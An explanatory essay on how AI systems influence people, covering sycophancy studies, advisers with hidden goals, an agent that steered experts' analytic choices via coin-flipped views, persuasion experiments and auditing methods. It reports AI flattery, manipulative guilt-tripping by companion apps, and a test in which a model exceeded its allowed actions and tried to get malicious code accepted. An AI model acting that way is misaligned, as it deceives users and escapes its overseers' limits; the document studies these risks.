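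Participants rated the flattering answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trains its model on such reactions will therefore tend to make it more flattering. Stanford (2026) reported that participants were also equally likely to judge the flattering and unflattering models objective. The senior author, Dan Jurafsky, said users know that these models flatter them but don't know that the flattery makes users more self-centered and dogmatic.

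### Advice with a hidden goal

A chatbot may be able to change people's choices without flattering them. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to make three imaginary decisions each with an AI adviser. Some made financial decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, and others decided how to handle an emotional problem, such as a fight with a close friend. Each decision had one best option and three worse ones, such as choosing a product that locks the buyer into a subscription, or blaming oneself for the fight.

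People rated the options before and after talking to one of three advisers. One was neutral, one had a hidden goal of promoting a worse option, and one had the same goal plus established psychological tactics. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) explains that the hidden goal was a score in the adviser's instructions, with 100 points if the user chose the target option, 50 for another worse one and none for the best.

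| Adviser | Financial: switched to a worse option | Financial: switched to the best | Emotional: switched to a worse option | Emotional: switched to the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives different financial figures, 35.8% for the neutral adviser and 62.3% for the one with a hidden goal. The reported effect size helps to decide between them. Cohen's $h$ compares two proportions:

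$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_1} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_2}.$$

The reported value of 0.68, usually considered medium to large, matches the figures in the table, but those in the abstract would give 0.54. The final version, published in *PNAS* in September 2026, reports the results differently. According to Nonalgorithmic, the hidden goal multiplied the odds of preferring a worse option by roughly five to eight. The shift was as much as 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones.

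These effects are much larger than those of warmth or flattery, but participants also had less to lose. Nobody spent money or risked a friendship, and people couldn't look up reviews because the researchers had invented the products. Most people who accepted Zac and colleagues' fake investment offer backed out once they had to choose an amount to pay, and the same might happen here.

Giving an adviser tactics didn't reliably make it more persuasive. Its main tactic was to make people feel good, which it tried in 46% of its replies about emotional problems and 30% of those about purchases. It seldom used guilt. Yet it influenced people no more than the adviser with only a goal, so neither approval nor guilt seems necessary for the effect. The simplest explanation is that people follow advice because it is usually worth following, just as birds dive when they hear a shrike's alarm call because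 such calls are usually worth heeding.

Giving the adviser tactics may have made people more likely to suspect it. In financial decisions, 29% of people whose adviser had tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13% of those whose adviser had only a goal. Still, 79% of the first group and 87% of the second called their adviser helpful.

### Designed or learned?

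Sabour and colleagues wrote the hidden goal themselves, De Freitas and colleagues chose the farewells, and Kirk and colleagues set the warmth. Their experiments measure what a chatbot can do to people when someone has decided it should, but we can't learn from them how often commercial chatbots end up behaving this way, or why.

There is direct evidence that training can make a model sycophantic without anyone intending it. OpenAI was trying to improve its model's answers, and its use of user ratings in training helped make the model flatter users. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the rise in relationship-seeking between 2023 and 2025 could have the same origin, but some developers may have deliberately made their models friendlier.

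It is harder to tell why some companion apps guilt-trip users who try to leave. Flourish's chatbot never pressed users to stay, and the company wasn't trying to keep them talking, which suggests that a company's choices matter. But an audit of replies can't show whether the other companies wrote the guilt trips into their instructions, trained on session length, or started from a model that had learned this kind of language from romance novels.

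A model can also manipulate people as a step toward some unrelated goal. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes a test in which a model was supposed to solve a cybersecurity challenge. It went beyond what the testers had allowed and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

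## Can people tell when they are being steered?

People can fail to notice that someone tried to influence them, that the attempt worked, or whose interest it served. A shopper may not notice that a website has grayed out the reject button, or may notice but wrongly think it didn't affect their choice. A traveler may know that a chatbot talked them into a hotel, and be grateful for it, without knowing that the hotel pays for recommendations.

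Premise 5, that people often will not notice what is moving them, could be true of one of these failures and false of another, so researchers have to test them separately. They can ask people whether they noticed the attempt, but to check people's beliefs about its effect, they also need a comparison group. Even people who notice a push may not know whose interest it serves. Most of Sabour and colleagues' participants called their adviser helpful, even when it had a hidden goal of promoting a worse option.

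### Advice decided by coin flip

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a trial that measured both an AI agent's influence and what people said about it afterwards. The researchers asked 50 professionals trained in causal inference, the statistics of working out what caused what, to analyze data for a fictional farming cooperative. Anthropic ran the study and makes Claude Code, the coding agent each analyst used. People usually assume that an expert who hands work to an agent still makes the decisions that matter, and the researchers wanted to know whether that is true (Anthropic, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls*, 2026).

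The cooperative's board had to decide whether to roll out its voluntary advisory service for members to every farm or discontinue it. The board wanted to see productivity rise by about 3 to 4% but hadn't defined productivity, so the analysts had to make four decisions before they could produce an estimate. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options, and the Chinese news article *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (新智元, 2026) gives the results for each decision.

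| Decision | Options | Analysts who followed the agent |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | All farms equally, or larger producers more | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Changes over time, or levels with statistical adjustments | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | Enrolled farms only, or the full membership | 81% |

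A competent analyst could defend either option in each row, but each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, as much as the board's threshold.

A separate coin flip for each analyst and decision determined which option the agent would favor. Hidden instructions required the agent to treat that option as its own view, raise it when the decision came up and make the strongest case the data allowed. They also prohibited lying, inventing data or hiding unfavorable results, and allowed the agent to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Because the favored option was chosen at random, the analysts' decisions should have matched it about half the time if the agent had no influence, but they matched it 86% of the time.

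Even an agent with no influence would often match the analyst by luck, so 86% is not the share of decisions that the agent changed. Let $a$ be the share of analysts who choose option A when the agent favors A, and $b$ the share who choose A when it favors B. If the two groups are equally large, the share who follow the agent is

$$f = \frac{a + (1-b)}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a - b = 2f - 1.$$

When $f$ is 0.86, the difference is 0.72. Herdagdelen and colleagues report the same figure, 72 percentage points, with a margin of error from 60 to 83. If nobody rejected an option just because the agent favored it, the coin flip determined about 72% of the decisions. In the other 28%, the analyst would have chosen the same option either way, and half of those choices matched the coin by chance.

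To explain why the analysts followed so often, KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article, compares the agent to an anchor, a first number or proposal that later discussion stays close to. In 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its view before the analyst had taken a side, and many analysts probably had no opinion yet. In 39% of them, the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives.

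Going first can't fully explain this, though. In 38 cases the analyst had already expressed a preference. When the agent then disagreed, 60% of analysts switched, compared with 6% when it agreed. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan. The agent wrote the code and then argued against two points in the plan, and the analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation."

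The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Of the analysts, 54% recommended a rollout when the agent favored one and 36% did when it opposed one, a difference that could be due to chance ($p = 0.069$). By that stage the analysts had an estimate, and their recommendation mostly depended on whether it passed the board's threshold.

But the agent had already influenced the estimate. Using only the coin flips for the four earlier decisions, the researchers could predict 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61% if they had always guessed the more common answer. The 82% is a rough figure because they hadn't planned this analysis and it included at most 50 recommendations. Still, if every earlier choice pushes the estimate upward, an analyst who applies the threshold faithfully will recommend a rollout.

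### Influence without a drive

The agent in this trial gave the analysts honest reasons. It didn't flatter them, make them feel guilty or act as if it needed them. According to KIberblick, the researchers attributed its influence to "making the case for only one option". It rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other.

That means the trial doesn't fit the model of the cuckoo and the warbler well. The analysts could read every argument on the screen, so they had reasons they could inspect and reject, which fits the usual definition of persuasion. This also weakens 新智元's comparison of the agent to the thieves in the film *Inception*, who plant ideas in people's dreams. But the analysts couldn't inspect how the agent had selected its arguments. It would have argued just as confidently for the opposite choice if the coin had landed the other way.

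The analysts may also have had good reason to rely on the agent. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report, says that analysts who worked without AI took a median of 90 minutes, and 55% of their analyses had serious errors in method or code. Analysts who used the agent took a median of 65 minutes, and 6% of their analyses had such errors. The group without AI had only 11 people, who according to 新智元 chose to work that way, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But an agent that writes good code gives people a reason to trust its advice, even on questions where a coin toss decided its view.

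The analysts also had little to lose by following the advice. The cooperative didn't exist, and an analyst who had no preference between two defensible methods lost nothing by using the one the agent recommended. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along. The trial therefore shows how easily an agent can sway experts' choices between defensible options, but not that it can lead them into choices they would recognize as bad.

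The researchers told the agent to take a side, and they used a single task with synthetic data. They also registered their analysis plan only after 17 people had started. The analysts knew the statistical methods but not farming, and nearly a third had at most two years of experience as analysts. Wright (2026), in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, suggests that experienced farmers or board members might have resisted more. That seems likely for how to measure a farm's productivity, because a farmer would probably already have a view on it.

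In the trial, more experience, more education, higher self-rated expertise and lower trust in AI didn't reliably protect participants. With 50 people, the researchers could have missed a moderate difference, so the result is better evidence against strong protection than against weaker protection.

### What the analysts said afterwards

After the task, the researchers asked the analysts why they had chosen each option over the alternative. The analysts couldn't look back at their conversations with the agent. They remembered most of their decisions correctly, and 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, some almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

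These figures don't prove that 85% of the analysts were unaware of the agent's influence. The analysts were asked for their reasons, and people often give a reason without saying where they got it. Someone who learns from a colleague that yield per hectare leaves out the price of fertilizer may later give that as a reason without mentioning the colleague, even if they remember who told them.

The analysts also rated whose recommendation it was, and 52% rated it as more their own than the agent's. That isn't clearly wrong either, since the agent's direct effect was modest. An analyst would have had to trace the recommendation back through the estimate to four earlier choices to see how much of it came from the agent.

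Analysts' confidence was not a useful sign of whether they were being steered. Those who followed the agent on all four decisions rated their confidence at 71 on average, compared with 73 for those who departed from it at least once. On this scale, 0 meant the recommendation was no better than a coin flip, and 100 meant the analyst would stake their professional reputation on it.

The analysts could all see that the agent had opinions, so they noticed the attempt to influence them, or at least could have. According to Wright, six even guessed that the study was about AI's influence on people, but none suspected that a coin flip had decided the agent's views. Their answers leave it uncertain how well they understood the agent's effect on them. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence, which seems right even if we read their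 answers generously.

### Why people explain their choices badly

In their 1977 paper *Telling more than we can know*, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. In their view, people explain a choice by applying a theory about what usually causes such choices, as an observer would.

In Nisbett and Wilson's best-known example, shoppers were asked to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings on display. They favored the pair on the far right over the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when asked to explain their choice, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered when the researchers asked about it directly.

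Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that the paper claimed too much, because many of the experiments asked people for something they had no way of knowing. When a researcher shows two groups different versions of a situation, the effect is the difference between the groups' responses, but each person has seen only one version. Failing to report that difference doesn't show that someone is blind to their own thinking.

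Ben Newell and David Shanks questioned the stockings example in a 2014 review. Shoppers may have looked at the pairs from left to right and settled on the last pair because nothing earlier had been better. Position would then have affected the choice only by determining which pair they saw last. A shopper who said the pair on the right seemed at least as good as the others would have described their reasoning correctly.

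Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can report fairly accurately what they are thinking while they do a task. Their reports become less reliable when a researcher asks them afterwards to explain why they did something, because they then have to fill in what they can't remember.

The critics' points also apply to the coin-flip trial. An analyst who wrote that difference-in-differences was better because it removes fixed differences between farms may have been giving the true reason. But the analyst couldn't know that a different coin flip would have supplied a different reason, which they would probably have accepted too. A reason can be sincere and sound without explaining why someone chose one option over the other.

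Experience in a field may make these explanations more convincing without making them more accurate. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave real estate agents listings with manipulated prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the listed price swayed their valuations as much as it did those of undergraduates. The students admitted the influence, while the agents largely denied it and credited the property's features, the neighborhood and their professional judgment. Experts know more respectable reasons for a valuation, so they can more easily find one that fits.

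### Writing assistants and investment advice

A writing assistant can influence people without stating an opinion. It suggests the next few words, and the writer accepts them or keeps typing. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant set up to favor one side. Another 500 people then rated the opinions in the posts.

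The assistant changed what people wrote, though hurried writers may have accepted its suggestions just to save effort. But it also shifted the opinions the same people gave in a survey afterwards, when no assistant was suggesting answers. Jakesch and colleagues measured them right after the task, so the shift may have faded quickly.

In two later experiments with 2,582 people, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues again found that opinions moved toward the side the assistant favored. Most people did not realize that the suggestions were biased or that they had been influenced. Warning people about the bias did not make the shift smaller, so failing to notice the bias may not be why their opinions moved.

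The influence of these assistants was harder to notice than that of the agent in the coin-flip trial, where analysts could tell which arguments came from the agent. When a writer accepts half a sentence from an assistant, the whole sentence looks like their own, and they may later treat it as evidence of what they think.

Disliking advice from machines does not seem to protect people from being influenced by it. In investment experiments that Kappes and colleagues reported in 2026, AI advice had as much influence as human advice, even on people who preferred human advice. Their preference may have reflected whom they wanted to deal with more than whom they believed. A survey asking people whether they trust AI is therefore a poor guide to how much it influences them. In the coin-flip trial, trust in AI also made no reliable difference.

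### Noticing a dark pattern

Many people don't know how to spot dark patterns, although these should be easier to notice than a one-sided argument because they are visible on the screen. When Linda Di Geronimo and colleagues tested 589 people on popular mobile apps in 2020, most failed to recognize the dark patterns. People did better after the researchers had told them about the problem.

Kerstin Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues surveyed 406 people in 2021 and got a more encouraging result. Respondents generally knew that manipulative designs could influence them, and often recognized such designs, especially if they were young. But they were unsure what harm they might suffer, and the researchers concluded that awareness alone didn't enable people to resist. The paper's title quotes a respondent who felt "definitely manipulated" even when aware of it.

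The two studies are compatible because a survey about manipulation prompts people to look for it, as Di Geronimo and colleagues' explanation did, while someone buying a train ticket is thinking about the trip. The rate at which people recognize manipulation in a survey is therefore probably an upper limit on how often they notice it in everyday use.

How much it helps to notice steering also depends on the design. A customer who notices a preselected box can easily uncheck it, but one who notices an obstacle still has to get past it. Subtle designs are also harder to notice, which may be why Luguri and Strahilevitz's mild version caused less anger than the aggressive one.

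### Why an auditor can see what a user can't

Suppose a million people each choose between A and B, and half would choose A without any influence. A system that raises that share to 55% changes 50,000 decisions, assuming it doesn't drive anyone away from A.

Now consider one of the 550,000 people who chose A. Of that group, 500,000 would have done so anyway, so the chance that the system made the difference for this person is

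$$\frac{50{,}000}{550{,}000} = \frac{1}{11}.$$

Even someone who knew exactly what the system did and how well it worked should conclude that it probably hadn't changed their own choice. Ten out of eleven people would be right about this, even though the system changes 50,000 decisions.

An auditor can find the effect by comparing groups. If $p_1$ is the share choosing A without the push and $p_2$ the share with it, the number of people needed in each group is about

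$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}.$$

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real effect of this size, called power, at 80%. For a rise from 50% to 55%, the sum in the brackets is 0.4975 and the squared difference is 0.0025, so each group needs about 1,560 people.

| Share choosing A | Decisions changed per million | People needed per group |
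|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 100,000 | About 385 |
| 50% to 55% | 50,000 | About 1,560 |
| 50% to 51% | 10,000 | About 39,000 |

An effect one-fifth as large takes about 25 times as many people to detect. A large platform can still detect a one-point effect in an afternoon, while an outside researcher who has to pay each participant may never detect it. A single user who made one such decision a day, with the push on half of the days, would need more than eight years to collect enough decisions to detect even the five-point effect. They would also have to know which days those were.

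The effect in the coin-flip trial was so large that about ten analysts per group would have been enough to detect it. But the analysts' finished reports alone would not have revealed it. A coin flip decided which option the agent favored for each analyst, so the agent pushed about as many analysts toward one option as toward the other, and the totals would have looked balanced. The effect appears only when someone compares each analyst's choice with the option the agent favored.

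The same could happen with a system that tailors its pushes to individuals. If it moves some people toward A and others toward B, an auditor who counts only the total for A may see no change. The auditor therefore needs a log of which version each person got, which way it pushed, and what the person chose. The log should also include people who left partway through, because otherwise a push that drives away everyone who would have refused will look successful. Where money is involved, the log should run long enough to record refunds and cancellations.

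These records aren't enough unless the system assigns versions at random. Suppose it shows a sales message only to people it predicts are likely to buy, and 60% of them buy, compared with 40% of those who don't see the message. That 20-point difference could arise even if the message did nothing, because the system chose people who were already more likely to buy. Random assignment makes the message the only systematic difference between the groups. Companies that already test different versions on random groups of users have such data, so an auditor with access to it might not need a new experiment.

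Sometimes an auditor has no second version to compare. KIberblick reports that when the researchers ran their agent without assigning it any views, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If thousands of analysts used this agent, it would push nearly all of them the same way, and their agreement could look like independent confirmation. The auditor would have to create a second version by instructing some copies of the agent to argue for the other side, as Herdagdelen and colleagues did, or to present both sides.

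An auditor who decides on one outcome in advance is less likely to be misled by chance. At the 5% significance level, someone who checks 20 unrelated outcomes of a harmless system should expect about one false alarm. Even an audit with 80% power to detect a five-point effect will miss a real effect of that size about one time in five, so a single negative result doesn't show that a system is harmless.

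Comparing groups can't establish whose interest a push serves. For that, an auditor has to know the system's instructions, what its developer trained it to achieve, and who pays when people choose A. The analysts in the coin-flip trial couldn't have discovered the coin flip by questioning the agent's arguments, because it was in instructions they couldn't read.

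## How far could a more capable system go?

The agent in the coin-flip trial influenced analysts by arguing for one side, and researchers have also measured how AI's influence has grown mainly through argument. In a typical experiment, people give an opinion, discuss it with a chatbot that takes a side, then give their opinion again.

### What makes a model more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models for an average of nine minutes. Their study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later appeared in *Science*. In the average condition, a conversation moved people 9.4 points toward the model's side on a 100-point scale. The researchers also estimated how much several changes added to this shift.

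| Change | Added shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much training compute | 1.6 points |
| A newer GPT-4o instead of an older one thought to be the same size | 3.5 points |
| Picking replies with a predictor of opinion change (open-source models) | 2.3 points |
| The same method, applied to finished commercial models | 0.6 points |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
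| Personalizing the arguments | 0.4 points |

A model's size mattered less than its post-training. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute, a developer would need about $10^{3.5/1.59} \approx 160$ times as much compute to match the 3.5-point difference between the two versions of GPT-4o.

The researchers trained the predictor on 56,283 earlier conversations to estimate how much each reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot then wrote at least 12 possible replies at every turn and sent the highest-scoring one. This raised the effect of a small open-source model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o. So a system can become more persuasive without becoming more capable at anything else. With every advantage combined, the researchers estimated an average shift of 15.9 points, and 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start.

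Persuasion seems to be harder in elections. In trials published in *Nature* in 2025, David Rand and colleagues had chatbots argue for a candidate in a national election. According to Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, and a pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward Trump. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. The chatbots had these effects even though, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

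### Against human experts

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI-generated content could be as persuasive as human-written content in experiments. A few months later, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI was more persuasive than every group of people they tested. These groups included debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters helped choose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

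| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The coaching let debaters practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. The coaching may have helped a little, but the improvement could be due to chance.

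The researchers also tested whether AI could get people to give away money, comparing it with canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years. After a conversation, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more, and those who talked to AI gave 21.3 pence more. AI therefore had more than three times as large an effect, but only £1 was at stake, and the canvassers had to type instead of speaking.

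### Arguments or drives?

The largest measured shifts in opinion came from facts and claims, which counts against the idea that AI influences people only through their drives. In the 2025 experiments, telling a model to use facts worked better than any other instruction. Two techniques from political psychology did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive: appealing to the listener's moral values, and "deep canvassing", which relies on sympathetic listening. Waldron reports that models in the election trials became far less persuasive when researchers barred them from using facts. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, add that emotional appeals were less common in those trials and less effective.

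The contest with the debaters suggests the same thing. AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Under those limits, AI also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

The models' claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. In the 2025 experiments, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate when the researchers told it to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. But telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive, so the errors seem to be a by-product. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model asked for ever more facts may run out of reliable ones. People in the 2026 contest hardly noticed the inaccuracies. The share of inaccurate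 claims had almost no correlation ($r = 0.05$) with how strongly people felt that their partner had lied or made things up.

One explanation is that people treat a large number of claims as a cue that the case is strong. This normally works, because a person who can produce 37 relevant facts in a quarter of an hour usually knows the subject. But a language model can produce as many claims even when the case is weak. Hackenburg and colleagues consider this explanation possible, but their data fit two others equally well. Each claim may persuade people a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that works on a given person. Even if the first explanation is right, people learn to use this cue when judging expertise, and it has no obvious link to hunger, attachment or status.

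Getting people to act seems to work differently from changing their opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had chatbots ask British adults to sign real petitions, using one of eight strategies. Facts about the issue changed opinions most but raised signing least, by 16.2 percentage points. A mixture of all the strategies raised it most, by 23.7 points. The other strategies included stirring emotions, getting people to imagine regretting inaction, and starting with small commitments, some of which are closer to what a drives account would predict. But the best strategy beat the worst by only 7.5 points, so no single appeal worked much better than the rest. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, and signing required only a name and an email address.

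### Searching for stimuli that work

A more capable system might search for signals that no person would think of. In 2020, Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan built a simple version of such a system. They trained one neural network to imitate how people play certain games, then trained a second network, the adversary, against the imitation before they tested it on real players.

In one game, people repeatedly chose between two options, hoping for a reward. An adversary decided which choices would be rewarded, but it had to assign each option the same number of rewards over the whole game. It still got people to choose its target option about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It could do this by placing the other option's rewards on turns when the player was unlikely to choose it, so those rewards went unseen. In another game, people had to press a button for some shapes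 and not for others, and the adversary increased their mistakes by almost a quarter just by changing the order of the shapes.

Ohad Dan and colleagues later ran a competition to design reward schedules for a similar two-option game. The most successful schedule, which came from a mathematical model of how people learn, beat those based on general psychological principles. So an accurate model of people can be more useful than good intuition, at least when people have only two buttons to press, little to lose and no other source of information.

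In 2019, Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo took a neural network that predicts how monkeys' visual systems respond to pictures and used it to design images that would excite particular neurons. The images made those neurons fire about 40% more than natural images did, so for those cells they were literally supernormal stimuli.

Later experiments applied the method to people. In 2023, Guy Gaziv and colleagues made small changes to photographs that led people to see a different kind of object. In 2024, Greta Tuckute and colleagues reported that a language model could pick out sentences that strongly activated the brain's language areas. Those sentences tended to be surprising or slightly malformed but not especially moving or convincing, so a system that maximizes activity in part of the brain hasn't necessarily found anything that people want or believe.

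### Knowing the target

Language models can infer things people haven't told them. In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 people's Reddit comments and asked it for personal details such as their location, income and sex. Its first guess was right about 85% of the time.

It is less clear that knowing such things about people helps a model persuade them. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024) reported a modest benefit from matching messages to people's politics, worth about $2 in a $100 donation for a typical difference in how liberal they were. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In the 2025 experiments with 19 models, tailoring never added more than one point, even when a model was given a person's age, party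 and explanation of their own view.

A made-up example suggests why tailoring arguments to each person may add little. Suppose argument A moves half of all people by 10 points and leaves the rest unmoved, while argument B moves only the other half. A model that uses one argument on everyone averages 5 points. A model that guesses each person's type, and is right with probability $a$, averages $10a$ points, so guessing right 54% of the time adds only 0.4 points. Doubling the effect takes near-perfect knowledge. But a chatbot that can write 300 words at a time can use both arguments on everyone, so it doesn't need to know anyone's type.

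Knowledge could be more valuable for choosing whom to approach and when. Frightened fiddler crabs respond more strongly to a male's shelter, and a person who has just lost a job may respond more strongly to an offer of easy money. A scammer gains a great deal from learning which bank someone uses. Trials that assign people at random to discuss rail policy can't detect these benefits.

### Patience over months

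A chatbot's persuasive effect fades without further conversations. In the 2025 experiments, about 40% of the effect remained after a month. In September 2026, the researchers who ran the contest with the debaters contacted participants again, typically ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable level. People who had talked to AI about Save the Children no longer gave detectably more than others.

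A system that talks to someone regularly could renew the effect before it fades. Suppose that each conversation shifts an opinion by $e$ points and that a share $r$ of the shift survives until the next one. If the shifts simply add up, the total approaches

$$e + er + er^2 + \dots = \frac{e}{1-r}.$$

If a conversation once a month produces a 10-point shift, and 40% of that shift survives to the next month, the total shift approaches a limit of about 17 points. If the conversations are weekly and the effect fades at the same monthly rate, about 81% survives from one week to the next, and the limit rises to about 52 points.

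The second figure is almost certainly too high, because a chatbot would run out of new facts and people would get tired of the subject. But it shows that the answer depends heavily on whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, which Hackenburg and colleagues say future research should test. The four-week trial of warm and cold chatbots doesn't settle this, because the warm ones' appeal faded while people's sadness at the end of conversations grew.

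The persuaders in these experiments were also strangers. Messages from people we already know can be unusually effective, and someone who has confided in a chatbot for a year may treat it more like a friend than a canvasser. If so, short trials with strangers underestimate how persuasive a system could become over months of conversation.

### Reaching many people

Attention is the main obstacle according to Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, who argues that being persuasive is the easy part. Suppose that a campaign wants to influence 10 million voters. It gets 2% of them to talk to its chatbot, 4% of those switch sides, and a third of the switchers stay switched until election day. That gives

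$$10{,}000{,}000 \times 0.02 \times 0.04 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 2{,}700 \text{ votes}.$$

A chatbot twice as persuasive would win about 5,300 votes, while getting 20% of voters to talk to it instead of 2% would win about 27,000. These numbers are invented, but most people don't want to spend ten minutes discussing politics with a campaign's software, and the participants in the trials were paid to do it.

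Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. At those rates, a campaign with $10 million could persuade about 130,000 to 210,000 people using AI, instead of 100,000. That is a real advantage, but a smaller one than we might expect from the low price of generating text.

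But a company whose assistant people already use has their attention. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, often for advice. If such an assistant slightly favored one side, its maker would not have to find or pay for an audience. The assistant would also tend to push everyone the same way, as the agent in the coin-flip trial did when it had no assigned views.

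### Is persuasion like Go?

The case for much greater influence starts from the idea that people have tried only a small share of the possible ways to influence each other. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that an AI could learn persuasion by imitating people, or through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and does more of whatever earns a reward. Reinforcement learning has already produced new strategies in the board game Go. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, partly with a move that experts at first took for a mistake. Its successor AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself, and beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none. People had studied Go for many centuries without finding some of these strategies, and they may also have missed ways of influencing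 each other.

AI is already more persuasive than skilled people in text, and Gausen reports that AI systems also beat humans at deception in the AI Security Institute's research. So human ability doesn't seem to be the upper limit.

Yet the contest with the debaters showed no sign of a secret strategy. When limited to human length and speed, AI was no better than the coached debaters, which suggests that it won by writing more, not by finding better arguments. Reading time limits how far that advantage can grow. In one of the studies, AI's replies averaged 294 words over about 6.5 turns, or roughly 1,900 words in all. At a typical reading speed of 240 words a minute, those take about 8 minutes to read, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Doubling the number of claims would probably require people to read faster or stay longer.

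Learning a new strategy also requires feedback. In Go, the rules determine who has won, and AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in its first three days of training. A conversation produces a single change of opinion, which also depends on the person's mood and how carefully they answer the survey. Suppose that such changes vary with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 20 points, and that one version of a message is better than another by $\delta = 1$ point. To detect the difference with the error rates used in the previous section, a researcher needs

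$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx 6{,}300$$

people for each version. At nine minutes each, that comes to almost 1,900 hours of conversation to settle one small question.

A large platform with a million suitable conversations a day could narrow the gap by making about 80 such comparisons daily. But its logs don't record what people believe, so it would mostly learn how to get replies, clicks and visits, as a feed does. Evidence about votes or lasting beliefs would arrive months later, if at all.

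Another way to get feedback is to predict it, as the 2025 experiments did. If the candidate replies differ in true persuasiveness with a standard deviation $s$, and the predictor's scores have a correlation $\rho$ with the truth, then picking the best-scoring of $n$ replies gains on average

$$\text{gain} = \rho\, s\, m_n,$$

where $m_n$ is the expected value of the largest of $n$ random draws from a standard bell curve. It is 1.63 for 12 replies and 3.24 for 1,000. Writing 1,000 replies instead of 12 would therefore only double the gain, while improving the correlation from 0.2 to 0.8 would quadruple it. The formula assumes that the predictor stays equally accurate for extreme replies, but a harder search is also more likely to find replies that the predictor overrates. Extra computing power is worth little here without better data about people.

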